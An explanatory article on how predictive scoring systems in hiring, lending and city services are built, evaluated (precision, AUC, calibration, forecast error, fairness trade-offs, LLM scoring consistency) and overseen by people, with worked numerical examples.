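# Predictive decision support in hiring, finance and city government: how reliable the predictions are and what people should decide

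## What do these systems predict, and who decides?

Predictive decision support is software that helps people and organisations make decisions by estimating how likely a future event is or how large a future quantity will be. Employers use it to rank job applicants, banks to decide who may borrow, and city agencies to choose which restaurant to inspect or which water main to dig up first. Each of these organisations has records of past cases and must act on a new one before knowing how it will turn out.

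The software, a decision-support system, usually attaches a score to each case: a number that often stands for the probability of an outcome. The outcome is the later event itself, such as a default, a resignation or a failed inspection. Typical products look like this:

| Sector | Product | What it predicts | What the organisation does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Applicant ranking | How well an applicant would do the job | Invites or rejects |
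| Hiring | Resignation forecast | Whether an employee will leave within, say, a year | Offers a raise, plans a replacement |
| Finance | Credit score | Whether a borrower will default | Lends, refuses, sets the interest rate |
| Finance | Fraud alert | Whether a payment is fraudulent | Blocks the payment or calls the customer |
| Finance | Cash-flow forecast | Money in and out over the coming weeks | Borrows, delays spending |
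| City | Inspection priorities | Whether a site will fail an inspection | Orders the visits |
| City | Pipe replacement | Whether a pipe will break in the next few years | Chooses which streets to dig up |
| City | Traffic and crime forecasts | How many vehicles or crimes a place will see | Times the signals, sends patrols |

Some of these outcomes are easy to define and check. A lender can define default as, for instance, ninety days without a payment, and look up which borrowers met that definition. An employer can't look up who is a good employee. Its files hold managers' ratings and earlier recruiters' choices, so a model trained on them predicts ratings and choices, which may or may not reflect the quality of the work. Crime forecasts have a similar problem, since police records contain only the crimes that people reported or officers found. *UK ICO report on automated decision making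 in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026) lists hiring tools that screen CVs, score suitability, run online assessments and analyse behaviour. A suitability score could mean almost anything unless the vendor states which outcome it predicts.

### From past records to a decision

Suppose a lender has records of 50,000 finished loans (the numbers here are invented). Each row gives facts that the lender knew on the day of the application, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job. One more column, which the lender filled in later, shows whether the borrower defaulted. Training means finding a formula that turns the early columns into a good guess at the late one. A common choice, logistic regression, is

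$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

where the $x$'s are the facts about an applicant, the $b$'s are weights, and $p$ is the estimated probability of default. The training procedure picks the weights that make the recorded pattern of defaults and repayments most probable. More elaborate models replace the formula with, say, hundreds of small decision trees, but they take the same table in and give the same kind of number out.

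A new applicant arrives, and the model gives him $p = 0.08$. That number recommends nothing yet. The lender also needs a threshold, the score at which the recommended action changes, and in this case the threshold comes from money. If a repaid loan earns £600 and a default costs £5,400, lending pays on average when

$$(1-p) \times 600 > p \times 5400,$$

which holds for any $p$ below 0.10. At 0.08 the expected profit is £120, so the system recommends approval. Now let the expected cost of a default rise to £7,900. The threshold falls to about 0.07, and the same man with the same score gets a recommendation to refuse. Somebody in the risk department made that choice, probably months earlier and without ever having heard of him.

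The recommendation then goes to a loan officer. She may override a recommendation to approve and refuse the applicant because she knows something that the table lacks, such as that his employer announced a closure last week. If she approves the loan, the lender finds out over the next couple of years whether he repays, and the result becomes a row in the next training table. If she refuses, there is no outcome to record, and the lender cannot learn from this case whether she was right.

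*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The distinction matters in the loan example because either the prediction or the threshold can be poor while the other is sound. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, makes the related point that a recommendation already contains choices about which data matter and what to infer from them, made before any person looks at the case.

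### Models that learned the outcome, and models that may not have

The lender's model learned from actual defaults. A language model that rates a loan file or a CV may never have been trained on such outcomes. It learned to continue a passage by training on vast amounts of text, and further training taught it to follow instructions. If asked to mark a CV out of ten against a job description, it will produce a mark. That mark draws on patterns in how people write about jobs and candidates, and not on records of later job performance unless the developers added them.

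A score of 0.08 from the credit model means that about eight in a hundred applicants with that score should default, which anyone with the records can check. An "8 out of 10" from a language model has no such meaning. The employer could give it one by running the model on past applicants and counting how many of those who scored 8 turned out well. It would have to keep the wording of the request and the version of the model the same, because changing either can change the scores.

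There are still reasons to use a language model. It can read free text, such as a borrower's explanation of a missed payment, which a table usually leaves out. An employer that has hired only twelve people, too few to train a conventional model on, can also use one. Fitting a model to past outcomes doesn't guarantee good predictions either, because the model reproduces whatever was peculiar about the old records. Many designs could combine the two approaches. A language model might extract facts from a document (years of experience, monthly rent) for a conventional model to score, or developers might train the language model further on known outcomes. The label "AI" covers all of these designs, so a buyer has to ask what outcome, if any, the developers fitted the score to, and whose records they used.

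### Three places for a person

People can do three different jobs around such a system. In *case-by-case review*, a reviewer decides each case, using the system's output as advice. In *supervision*, the system decides by itself while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong or the system raises an alert. In *rule-setting*, people choose the outcome to predict, the threshold and the kinds of case the system may handle, and then check the results in aggregate.

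Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use three terms common in the policy literature that roughly match these jobs: human-in-the-loop for case-by-case review, human-on-the-loop for supervision, and human-in-command for rule-setting. They would put a person in the loop where real-time judgement can prevent harm, and on the loop where monitoring and occasional intervention are enough, as in fraud detection. Human-in-command matches rule-setting only loosely. They define it as ultimate authority over a system's objectives, but their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which is case-by-case review.

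Under case-by-case review, a loan officer opens the file of the applicant with a score of 0.08. Under supervision, the system approves him within seconds, and an officer sees his name only if something triggers an alert. Under rule-setting, a credit committee has set the threshold at 0.10 and checks default rates once a month, and no person reviews his application. A lender can combine the three arrangements, and large lenders often have reason to.

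People disagree about which job deserves the most effort. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because the person can still stop an output before it takes effect. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that some of the banks and insurers it met in late 2025 wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits around the outcomes of whole systems. Several saw the rise of AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) as a challenge to the idea of a human in the loop. These firms have an interest in this view because they would save money on reviewers, but their argument has some merit. An officer who sees one loan at a time is unlikely to notice that defaults among self-employed borrowers have doubled since spring. A committee with a monthly chart will notice the increase, although it won't see that one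 applicant's income has a digit missing.

### What "a human makes the final decision" can mean

If 400 people apply for a job, a system might rank them, and a recruiter might read the top twenty applications and pick five people to interview. The ranking alone ruled out the other 380, though the employer can truthfully say that the recruiter made the final decision.

Something like this seems to be common. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many employers with automated recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions, meaning decisions with legal or similarly significant effects made without meaningful human involvement. *When the computer says no*, a commentary by the law firm Blake Morgan, says the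 problem arises particularly in shortlisting. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by another law firm, Browne Jacobson, makes the stronger claim that most employers believe they have decision support and the evidence shows otherwise. The ICO's "many" and "likely" are safer, because the employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them. Volunteers may be more confident in their practices than the average employer, which would make the result more striking, but that is a guess.

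Browne Jacobson explains that human involvement is meaningful only if the person can influence the outcome before it takes effect and has the authority and competence to change it. Each of these conditions can fail even when someone looks at every case.

In 2017, Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation. The EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool, and cites the case as an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when it is wrong. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of automation bias, since careful officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Stronger evidence would come from what officers did when the tool was wrong.

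Poland's public employment service is a clearer example of missing authority. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm placed job seekers in one of three categories, which determined how much help they got. Formally, advisers reviewed each case and could change the category. According to the EDPS, however, they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override the algorithm, and local managers sometimes discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

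Checks on the rules themselves can be just as ineffective. When Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a presumption of automation, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as though it decided alone and design its safeguards to match. The term "quasi-automation", which the EDPS takes from a 2019 paper by Wagner, applies equally to the recruiter and the Polish adviser. To remedy this, the recruiter needs to see some of the 380, while the adviser needs time and a manager who tolerates disagreement.

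### How widely organisations use them

Finance has the best figures. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that both the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. Most of the detail comes from the 105 firms that answered the full survey. Of these, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, and 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

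The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that one in fifty uses of AI in the 2024 survey involved fully autonomous decisions. That figure counts uses of AI, while the 2026 figure counts firms with a particular kind of agent, so comparing them cannot show that autonomy stood still. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reported that the 2024 survey also found some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of uses, so people did not make all the other decisions, even though full autonomy was rare.

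Language models and similar models account for much of the recent growth. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of uses. Few of these systems seem to be scoring borrowers. Firms favoured agents for internal productivity, coding and customer communications, and fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

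Outside the financial industry, adoption figures are lower and less specific. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that 20.0% of EU businesses used AI for any purpose in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that 4.7% of enterprises used AI for accounting or financial management in 2025, which is the closest there is to a figure for ordinary finance departments. The ICO's evidence on hiring doesn't include an adoption rate. There appears to be no comparable count for city governments, and most of what is known about public bodies comes from single deployments like the Polish one.

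None of these surveys measures predictive decision support specifically. "AI" also includes chatbots and coding assistants, and respondents may well leave out a credit formula their bank has used for decades. The finance survey's reassuring finding, that firms' agents mostly support human decisions, is also limited because it relies on the firms' own reports. The employers who spoke to the ICO believed much the same about their recruitment tools.

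### Two separate questions

Anyone who buys, runs or regulates such a system has to ask whether its predictions are good enough for their use, and whether the person using them improves the decision. These questions need separate answers, because a lender's officers could worsen the recommendations of an excellent model or catch most of the mistakes of a mediocre one.

One can in principle count how many errors human reviewers add or remove. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers override 60, correcting 25 wrong recommendations and reversing 35 right ones. The final decisions contain 100 − 25 + 35 = 110 errors, ten more than without the reviewers. A lender might still prefer the 110 errors if the 25 corrections involved large loans that would have defaulted and the 35 mistaken overrides involved small loans that would have earned a few pounds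 each.

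## How is the accuracy of a prediction measured?

Counting the errors that reviewers add or remove requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. For a yes-or-no prediction, that means waiting for the outcome and comparing it with the prediction. In an invented example, an employer has 10,000 employees, 500 of whom resign within a year. In January, a model flags the employees who are likely to leave. It flags 80% of those who later resign, but also 10% of those who stay.

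| | Left | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The 400 flagged people who left are true positives, and the 950 who stayed are false positives, or false alarms. The 100 leavers whom the model did not flag are false negatives, and the remaining 8,550 people are true negatives. *Sensitivity*, also known as recall, is the share of leavers that the model flagged (400 of 500, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of stayers that it did not flag (8,550 of 9,500, or 90%). *Precision* is the share of flagged people who left (400 of 1,350, or about 30%).

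A manager using the list needs to know its precision, the share of people on it who will leave. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity and specificity are calculated for people grouped by outcome, which nobody knows on the day of the prediction, while precision is calculated for the people flagged. Even with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, seven in ten names on this list are false alarms. There are nineteen stayers for every leaver, so the 10% of stayers wrongly flagged outnumber the 80% of leavers correctly flagged. The list is still far better than a random one, on which only 5% of people (the base rate) would leave.

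Overall accuracy, the share of predictions that were right, is 89.5%. A model that predicted nobody would leave would score 95%. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk paper, leaves accuracy out of its results for the same reason. In its data, 21.8% of borrowers defaulted, so predicting "no default" for everyone would have been 78% accurate.

Accuracy gives this odd result because it treats a false alarm and a missed leaver as equally bad. Compared with flagging nobody, the model gets 400 more people right and 950 more wrong. But suppose the employer would gladly hold nine unnecessary conversations to reach one person who is about to resign. Each false alarm then counts for a ninth of a leaver, and the model comes out ahead by 400 − 950/9, or about 294 leavers. Flagging everyone would give 500 − 9,500/9, which is about −556. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure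 of this kind, *net benefit*:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false positives, $N$ is the number of cases and $t$ is the threshold. A threshold of 10% implies the nine-to-one exchange. Their own example is a model for ovarian tumours, where the commonly recommended threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Net benefit still doesn't show that a conversation makes anyone stay. The employer would need a separate experiment for that.

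### Ranking

Sensitivity, specificity and precision all change when the threshold moves. If the employer flags fewer people, precision will usually rise and sensitivity will fall. To judge the scores without choosing a threshold, testers usually report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold, but the area under it has a simpler meaning. Pick one leaver and one stayer at random. The AUC is the probability that the leaver has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

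$$AUC = \frac{C + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{C + D + T}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs in the right order, $D$ the number in the wrong order and $T$ the number of ties. A model that ranks at random gets an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The employer has 500 × 9,500 = 4.75 million pairs. If it knows only who was flagged, 3.42 million of them are in the right order, 95,000 are in the wrong order and the rest are ties, which gives an AUC of 0.85. Lenders often quote the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, or 0.70 here. According to *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), ranking matters so much to lenders because a borrower's rank determines the rating class, which drives interest rates and fees.

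AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, and people disagree about whether that is a weakness. If only 100 of the 10,000 employees left, the AUC would still be 0.85 at the same sensitivity and specificity, but the model would flag 80 leavers and 990 stayers, a precision of 7.5%. Some researchers therefore prefer the area under a curve of precision against sensitivity (PR-AUC) when outcomes are rare. Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUC isn't misleading in such cases, because it is only meant to measure ranking. They accept, however, that no AUC is high enough to prove a model useful.

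PR-AUC is also easy to misread. The best model in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri et al., 2025) had a PR-AUC of 0.91 when predicting which loans borrowers would repay. However, borrowers repaid 80% of the loans, so a model with no skill would have scored 0.80. The best model's AUC was 0.73.

### Calibration

The lender in the earlier example, with its threshold of 10%, needs scores that match the true risks as well as put borrowers in the right order. It expects to make £120 on a loan with a score of 8%, but if the true risk is 12%, it loses £120 on average (0.88 × 600 − 0.12 × 5,400 = −120). Suppose the true risk is always one and a half times the score. The borrowers stay in the same order, so AUC and Gini don't change, but the lender loses money on average on the loans it approves with scores between about 6.7% and 10%.

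The error in this example is in calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Even carefully built models can have this error. The ovarian tumour model's ranking was excellent in a later group of 894 women, with an AUC of 0.91, but the group had 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

The simplest check compares totals. If the scores of 1,000 loans add up to 80 expected defaults, about 80 borrowers should default. A model can pass this check even if its scores are too high for some borrowers and too low for others, so the next step is to sort cases into groups by score, often ten, and compare the average score in each group with the share that had the outcome. A plot of these pairs shows which scores are too high or too low. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap across the groups, weighted by group size. Statisticians also fit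 a *calibration slope*, which is below 1 when the scores are too extreme, with high risks put too high and low risks too low.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of at most 0.005 on simulated borrowers and 0.021 to 0.047 on real data about home-equity credit lines. On the real data, the calibration slope ranged from 0.87 to 1.14 depending on how the data were split. Some of the error on the real data is probably due to chance, since small samples can make accurate probabilities look miscalibrated. About half of these borrowers defaulted, and an average error of two to five percentage points matters less at such high risks than near a 10% threshold, where an error of four points turned a gain into a loss.

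Miscalibration is often easy to repair. If developers have recent outcomes, they can use them to fit a simple curve that turns the old scores into better probabilities. Because the usual curve keeps every case in the same order, it can't improve the ranking. *CredWise* (2026), a study of a credit-risk system, compares the probabilities before and after such a correction and tracks the ranking measures separately.

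The *Brier score* combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A borrower with a predicted default probability of 0.08 adds 0.0064 to the sum if he repays and 0.8464 if he defaults. One advantage over accuracy is that the true probabilities score better on average than any others. A Brier score is hard to interpret unless it is compared with the score from giving everyone the base rate, which is 0.25 when half the cases have the outcome and 0.0475 when 5% do. If 5% of employees resign, a resignation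 model with a score of 0.04 therefore has only about 16% less error than giving every employee a 5% probability.

The Brier score can also make an expensive mistake look small. For loans with a true risk of 12%, predicting 12% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1056, and predicting 8% gives 0.1072. The difference is only 1.5%, but a lender using the 8% prediction approves loans that lose £120 each. Near a threshold, it is better to look at the calibration plot and the money gained or lost.

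### Forecasts of amounts

A finance department that forecasts next week's receipts needs different measures, because its forecasts will almost never be exactly right. The usual starting point is the *mean absolute error* (MAE), the average size of the errors. If four weekly forecasts are off by £10,000, £30,000, £5,000 and £15,000, the MAE is £15,000. The MAE ignores the direction of the errors, so the department should also check whether its forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

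Whether a mean absolute error (MAE) of £15,000 is good depends on how much receipts vary. Expressing the error as a percentage of actual receipts doesn't work well when receipts are small. A forecast of £10,500 for a week that brings in £500 has an error of 2,000%, and for a week with no receipts the percentage can't be calculated. Hyndman and Koehler (2005), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found that many of the measures then in use failed in common situations like these, and proposed the *mean absolute scaled error* as the standard. It divides the MAE by the average error of a naive forecast on past data. A naive forecast might assume, for instance, that next week's receipts will be the same as this week's. If that forecast missed by £20,000 on average, the department's scaled error is 0.75. For seasonal amounts, a fairer naive forecast would repeat the amount from the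 same week last year.

A scaled error below 1 doesn't prove that the method beats the naive forecast on new data. In an example from Hyndman's course *Forecasting in R*, a method has a scaled error of exactly 1 on the training data, the same as the naive forecast would get, and 0.76 on the test data. The test period may have been easier to predict. The department should run the naive forecast on the same test weeks and compare the two errors.

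Many forecasts come with a range, such as "between £180,000 and £240,000 with 90% probability". *Interval coverage* is the share of actual amounts that fall inside the range. Over a year of weekly forecasts with 90% ranges, about 47 of the 52 amounts should fall inside. If only 38 do, coverage is 73%, and a department that relies on the ranges has been keeping too little cash in reserve for bad weeks. Very wide ranges would achieve full coverage but be useless, so testers should also report the width.

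### Which cases to test on

A model can score very well on all of these measures when it is tested on the records it was trained on, because a flexible model fits chance patterns in those records as well as lasting ones. Testers therefore need cases that were not used in training, and what they can conclude depends on where those cases come from.

| Test | Cases | What a good result shows | What remains open |
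|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out | A random part of the records, kept out of training | The model works on new cases from the same time and place | Next year, other places |
| Cross-validation | Each part of the records in turn, after training on the rest | The same, with less dependence on one lucky split | Next year, other places |
| Later period | Cases from after the training period | The model survived the changes of that period | Larger or later changes |
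| Other site | Cases from another employer, bank or city | The model works in at least one other place | Places unlike that one |

A model's measured accuracy depends on which data it is tested on. *PDx* (2025), a paper on digital lending, reports that a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had an AUC of 0.769 on its training data, 0.701 on other loans from the same period and 0.678 on later loans. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions testing on cases outside the training sample and on cases from outside the period it covers.

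A hold-out test loses its value if developers use it repeatedly. Someone who builds fifty models and keeps the one that does best on the held-out cases has in effect used those cases for training. Even a test used only once can miss leakage, which occurs when records contain information from after the decision, and no test on old data rules out later drift.

### Baselines and chance

In the same lending study, a logistic regression had an AUC of 0.701 in training, far below the random forest's 0.769. On later loans, the logistic regression scored 0.682 and the random forest 0.678. Most of the random forest's apparent lead came from the training test being too easy. A good test therefore includes a simple baseline, such as the formula already in use, last week's value or a prediction that nobody will leave.

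A conventional model is also the natural baseline for judging a language model. AlMarri et al. compared three small open language models, which had seen no examples of past loans, with LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees. LightGBM reached an AUC of 0.73, while the language models reached 0.61 to 0.67. Averaging LightGBM's predictions with those of the best language model lowered the AUC to 0.70. Newer and larger language models might do better, but a lender shouldn't assume so without running the comparison.

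The gap of 0.004 between the logistic regression and the random forest could also be luck. A *95% confidence interval* shows how much chance might have affected a result. If testers repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* uses a standard formula that calculates the interval from the AUC and the numbers of cases with and without the outcome. For an AUC of 0.85 with 500 leavers and 9,500 stayers, the interval is about 0.83 to 0.87. For the same AUC in a company of 400 people with 20 leavers, it is 0.74 to 0.96, so the model could be anything from mediocre to excellent. Adding more stayers would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few leavers.

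Two models tested on the same cases need a paired comparison, because a batch of easy cases makes both look more accurate. The credit paper could not include one because the individual scores from the original experiment were not saved. It uses a stricter test instead, which treats the two results as independent. An organisation can avoid this problem by saving every score along with the outcome.

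### Why groups can't have equal errors on every measure

An overall figure may hide a model that works well for one group and badly for another. Testers therefore calculate the measures for each group, such as men and women or younger and older applicants. Suppose that a lender flags risky applicants in two groups of 1,000 people each. (Assume for simplicity that it learns who would have defaulted in both.)

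| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 100 |
| Would default, flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Would repay, flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups: half of the flagged applicants would default. The model also finds the same share of defaulters in each. But a reliable borrower in group A is more than twice as likely to get a wrongful flag as one in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this follows from arithmetic. If $p$ is a group's base rate, then

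$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times\text{sensitivity}.$$

When precision and sensitivity are equal but $p$ differs, the false positive rates must differ. The lender could equalise those rates by accepting unequal sensitivity or unequal precision.

Chouldechova responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The vendor replied that the ratings were equally precise for both groups, meaning that the same share of defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and because these rates differed, the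 ratings could not have both equal precision and equal error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of people who have the outcome is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

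The reasoning is short. Let $y$ be the average score of people with the outcome and $x$ the average score of people without it, and suppose that both are the same in every group. In a calibrated group, the average of all scores equals the base rate $p$, so

$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p, \quad\text{which gives}\quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y).$$

Two groups with different values of $p$ can share the same $x$ and $y$ only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which is perfect prediction. If the conditions are nearly met, either the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions must be nearly perfect. This applies to any way of assigning scores, including a human expert's.

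An organisation therefore has to choose between measures that matter to different people. The lender needs calibration, because without it an 8% score would mean a profitable loan in one group and a loss in the other. A borrower who would repay cares about her chance of being wrongly refused. The impact ratio, common in hiring audits, compares how often each group is selected and does not take outcomes into account. These theorems do not, however, excuse every gap between groups. A model may make more errors in one group because the data about that group are poor, which a lower AUC within that group would suggest. The base rates may also be wrong if the records are biased, as when arrests depend on where police patrol.

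### Does the same case get the same score twice?

A credit formula always gives the same applicant the same score, but a language model may give a CV 72 points on one run and 65 on the next, so testers also have to measure the model's consistency. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies two concepts from psychological testing. *Test-retest reliability* is agreement between runs with the same request and settings. *Parallel-forms reliability* is agreement between requests that mean the same but use different words. Both tests are still needed when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is set to zero.

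In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on financial tasks at temperature zero. Two small models gave identical output every time, while the largest did so in 12.5% of runs. With 16 runs per condition, the 95% interval for that figure is 3.5% to 36%, and five models are too few to show that larger models are less consistent, as they suggest. Their main measure also counted any difference in wording as a failure. That is reasonable for a document that an auditor must reproduce, but a lender may need only the same score and decision.

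How reliable a model appears can depend on the measure used. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models each marked 996 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 4. The *intraclass correlation* is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between runs. For the GPT model it was 0.935, which most textbooks would call excellent, but the model's marks agreed exactly across runs only 36% of the time. The differences averaged about a quarter of a point, so they would matter mainly for answers close to a pass mark.

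Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, turns the correlation into a margin of error in points:

$$\text{standard error of measurement} = SD \times \sqrt{1 - ICC}$$

where $SD$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $ICC$ the intraclass correlation. With a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.90, the margin is almost 5 points, enough to move many applicants across a cutoff. Webster had free chatbots from mid-2025 rate fictitious CVs in three rounds. In 13 of 39 combinations of model and job, scores shifted significantly between rounds, where chance alone would produce about two. Rankings were often steadier than the scores, which is good news for an employer that invites the top ten and less so for one that invites everyone above 70.

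Testers should also check whether a prediction changes when they change something that ought not to affect it. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) found that two older hiring tools produced substantially different personality profiles of the same person depending on whether they used the person's CV or LinkedIn page. Newer systems can be affected by the order in which they receive CVs. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb gave four language models 210 invented CVs for 14 jobs. All four picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer that uses a model to compare CVs in pairs should run every pair in both orders.

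Switching to another model can change decisions even if each model is consistent. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff score that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models' final judgements differed on 39% of CVs. An employer that replaces its model but keeps its cutoff of 70 changes its hiring standard, perhaps without noticing.

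High consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model predicted event attendees' ratings from their comments. The predictions from two runs were identical 87% of the time, but they agreed with the actual ratings only 67% of the time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, found that models reproduced their scores reliably but each erred in its own direction. Averaging many runs of such a model reduces random variation but does not remove this bias.

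A system could also be consistent because it ignores relevant information. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, the average score one model gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. So a consistency test needs to be paired with a second test, in which testers change something relevant and check whether the decision changes.

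Passing inconsistent cases to a person takes up that person's time, even when the system's recommendation was right. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested a system on 216 synthetic interview answers and withheld its recommendation unless three wordings of the same answer led to the same result. This rule held back 11 recommendations. Ten of them matched the reference judgements, which AI had helped produce. By that standard, a reviewer would have checked 11 cases to catch one error.

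## Why do predictions that test well fail in use?

In 2017 Epic, a large US healthcare software company, released a tool that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals used it. A 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63, as Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) recount in *Against Predictive Optimization*, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Several faults can make a tool perform worse in use than in testing. Most don't show up in the standard measures on held-out records, so each needs its own check.

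### Information from after the decision

Suppose the employer in the resignation example trains its model to predict in January who will leave that year, but takes the training data from current personnel records. These list everyone who left as having no remaining holiday, because payroll paid out their unused days. The model learns that a zero balance predicts resignation almost perfectly, and it scores well on a hold-out test because the held-out rows contain the same mistake. The following January, the people who are about to leave still have their holiday, so the model misses them.

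Some predictions test well but fail in use because of leakage, an error that makes a model look more accurate in testing than it is. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) cites a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan use the term broadly, to include errors such as testing a model on people who were also in its training data. Their running list, last updated in May 2024, has 41 reviews from 30 fields, which together found errors in 648 papers. The list only collects reviews that found problems, so it can't show how common leakage is overall.

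They also re-analysed four papers that claimed complex models were much better than logistic regression at predicting civil war. All four had leakage. Once they corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantively better. They add that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers.

To find leakage, developers can check when the data in each column was entered or last changed, and rebuild each row as it stood on the day of the decision. A column that nearly predicts the outcome by itself is suspect. The employer can also run the model on current staff for a year without showing anyone the scores. If accuracy falls far below the hold-out result, leakage is one likely explanation.

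### An outcome that stands in for another

A model predicts the outcome recorded in its training data, which is often a stand-in for what the organisation cares about. According to Wang and colleagues, the hiring company HireVue has used sales figures as the outcome for sales staff, one-year retention for flight attendants and client ratings for tutors. Optum, a health company, predicted costs to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but people with poor access to care cost less than their needs would suggest.

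Suppose two groups of employees do equally good work, but managers rate 30% of one group and 20% of the other as strong performers. A model that predicts these ratings well will tend to score the first group higher. It can still have a high AUC and be calibrated within each group, because every test compares its scores with the managers' ratings.

The employer needs a second measure of the work, such as grades given to 200 work samples by assessors who don't know the ratings. It could then check whether the model's scores predict those grades equally well in both groups. Assessors have biases too, but if the model predicts the ratings and not the grades, there is a problem with either the ratings or the grades. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) recommend that organisations check whether the outcome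 and the data suit the purpose before they build anything, which takes less work than discovering a mismatch afterwards.

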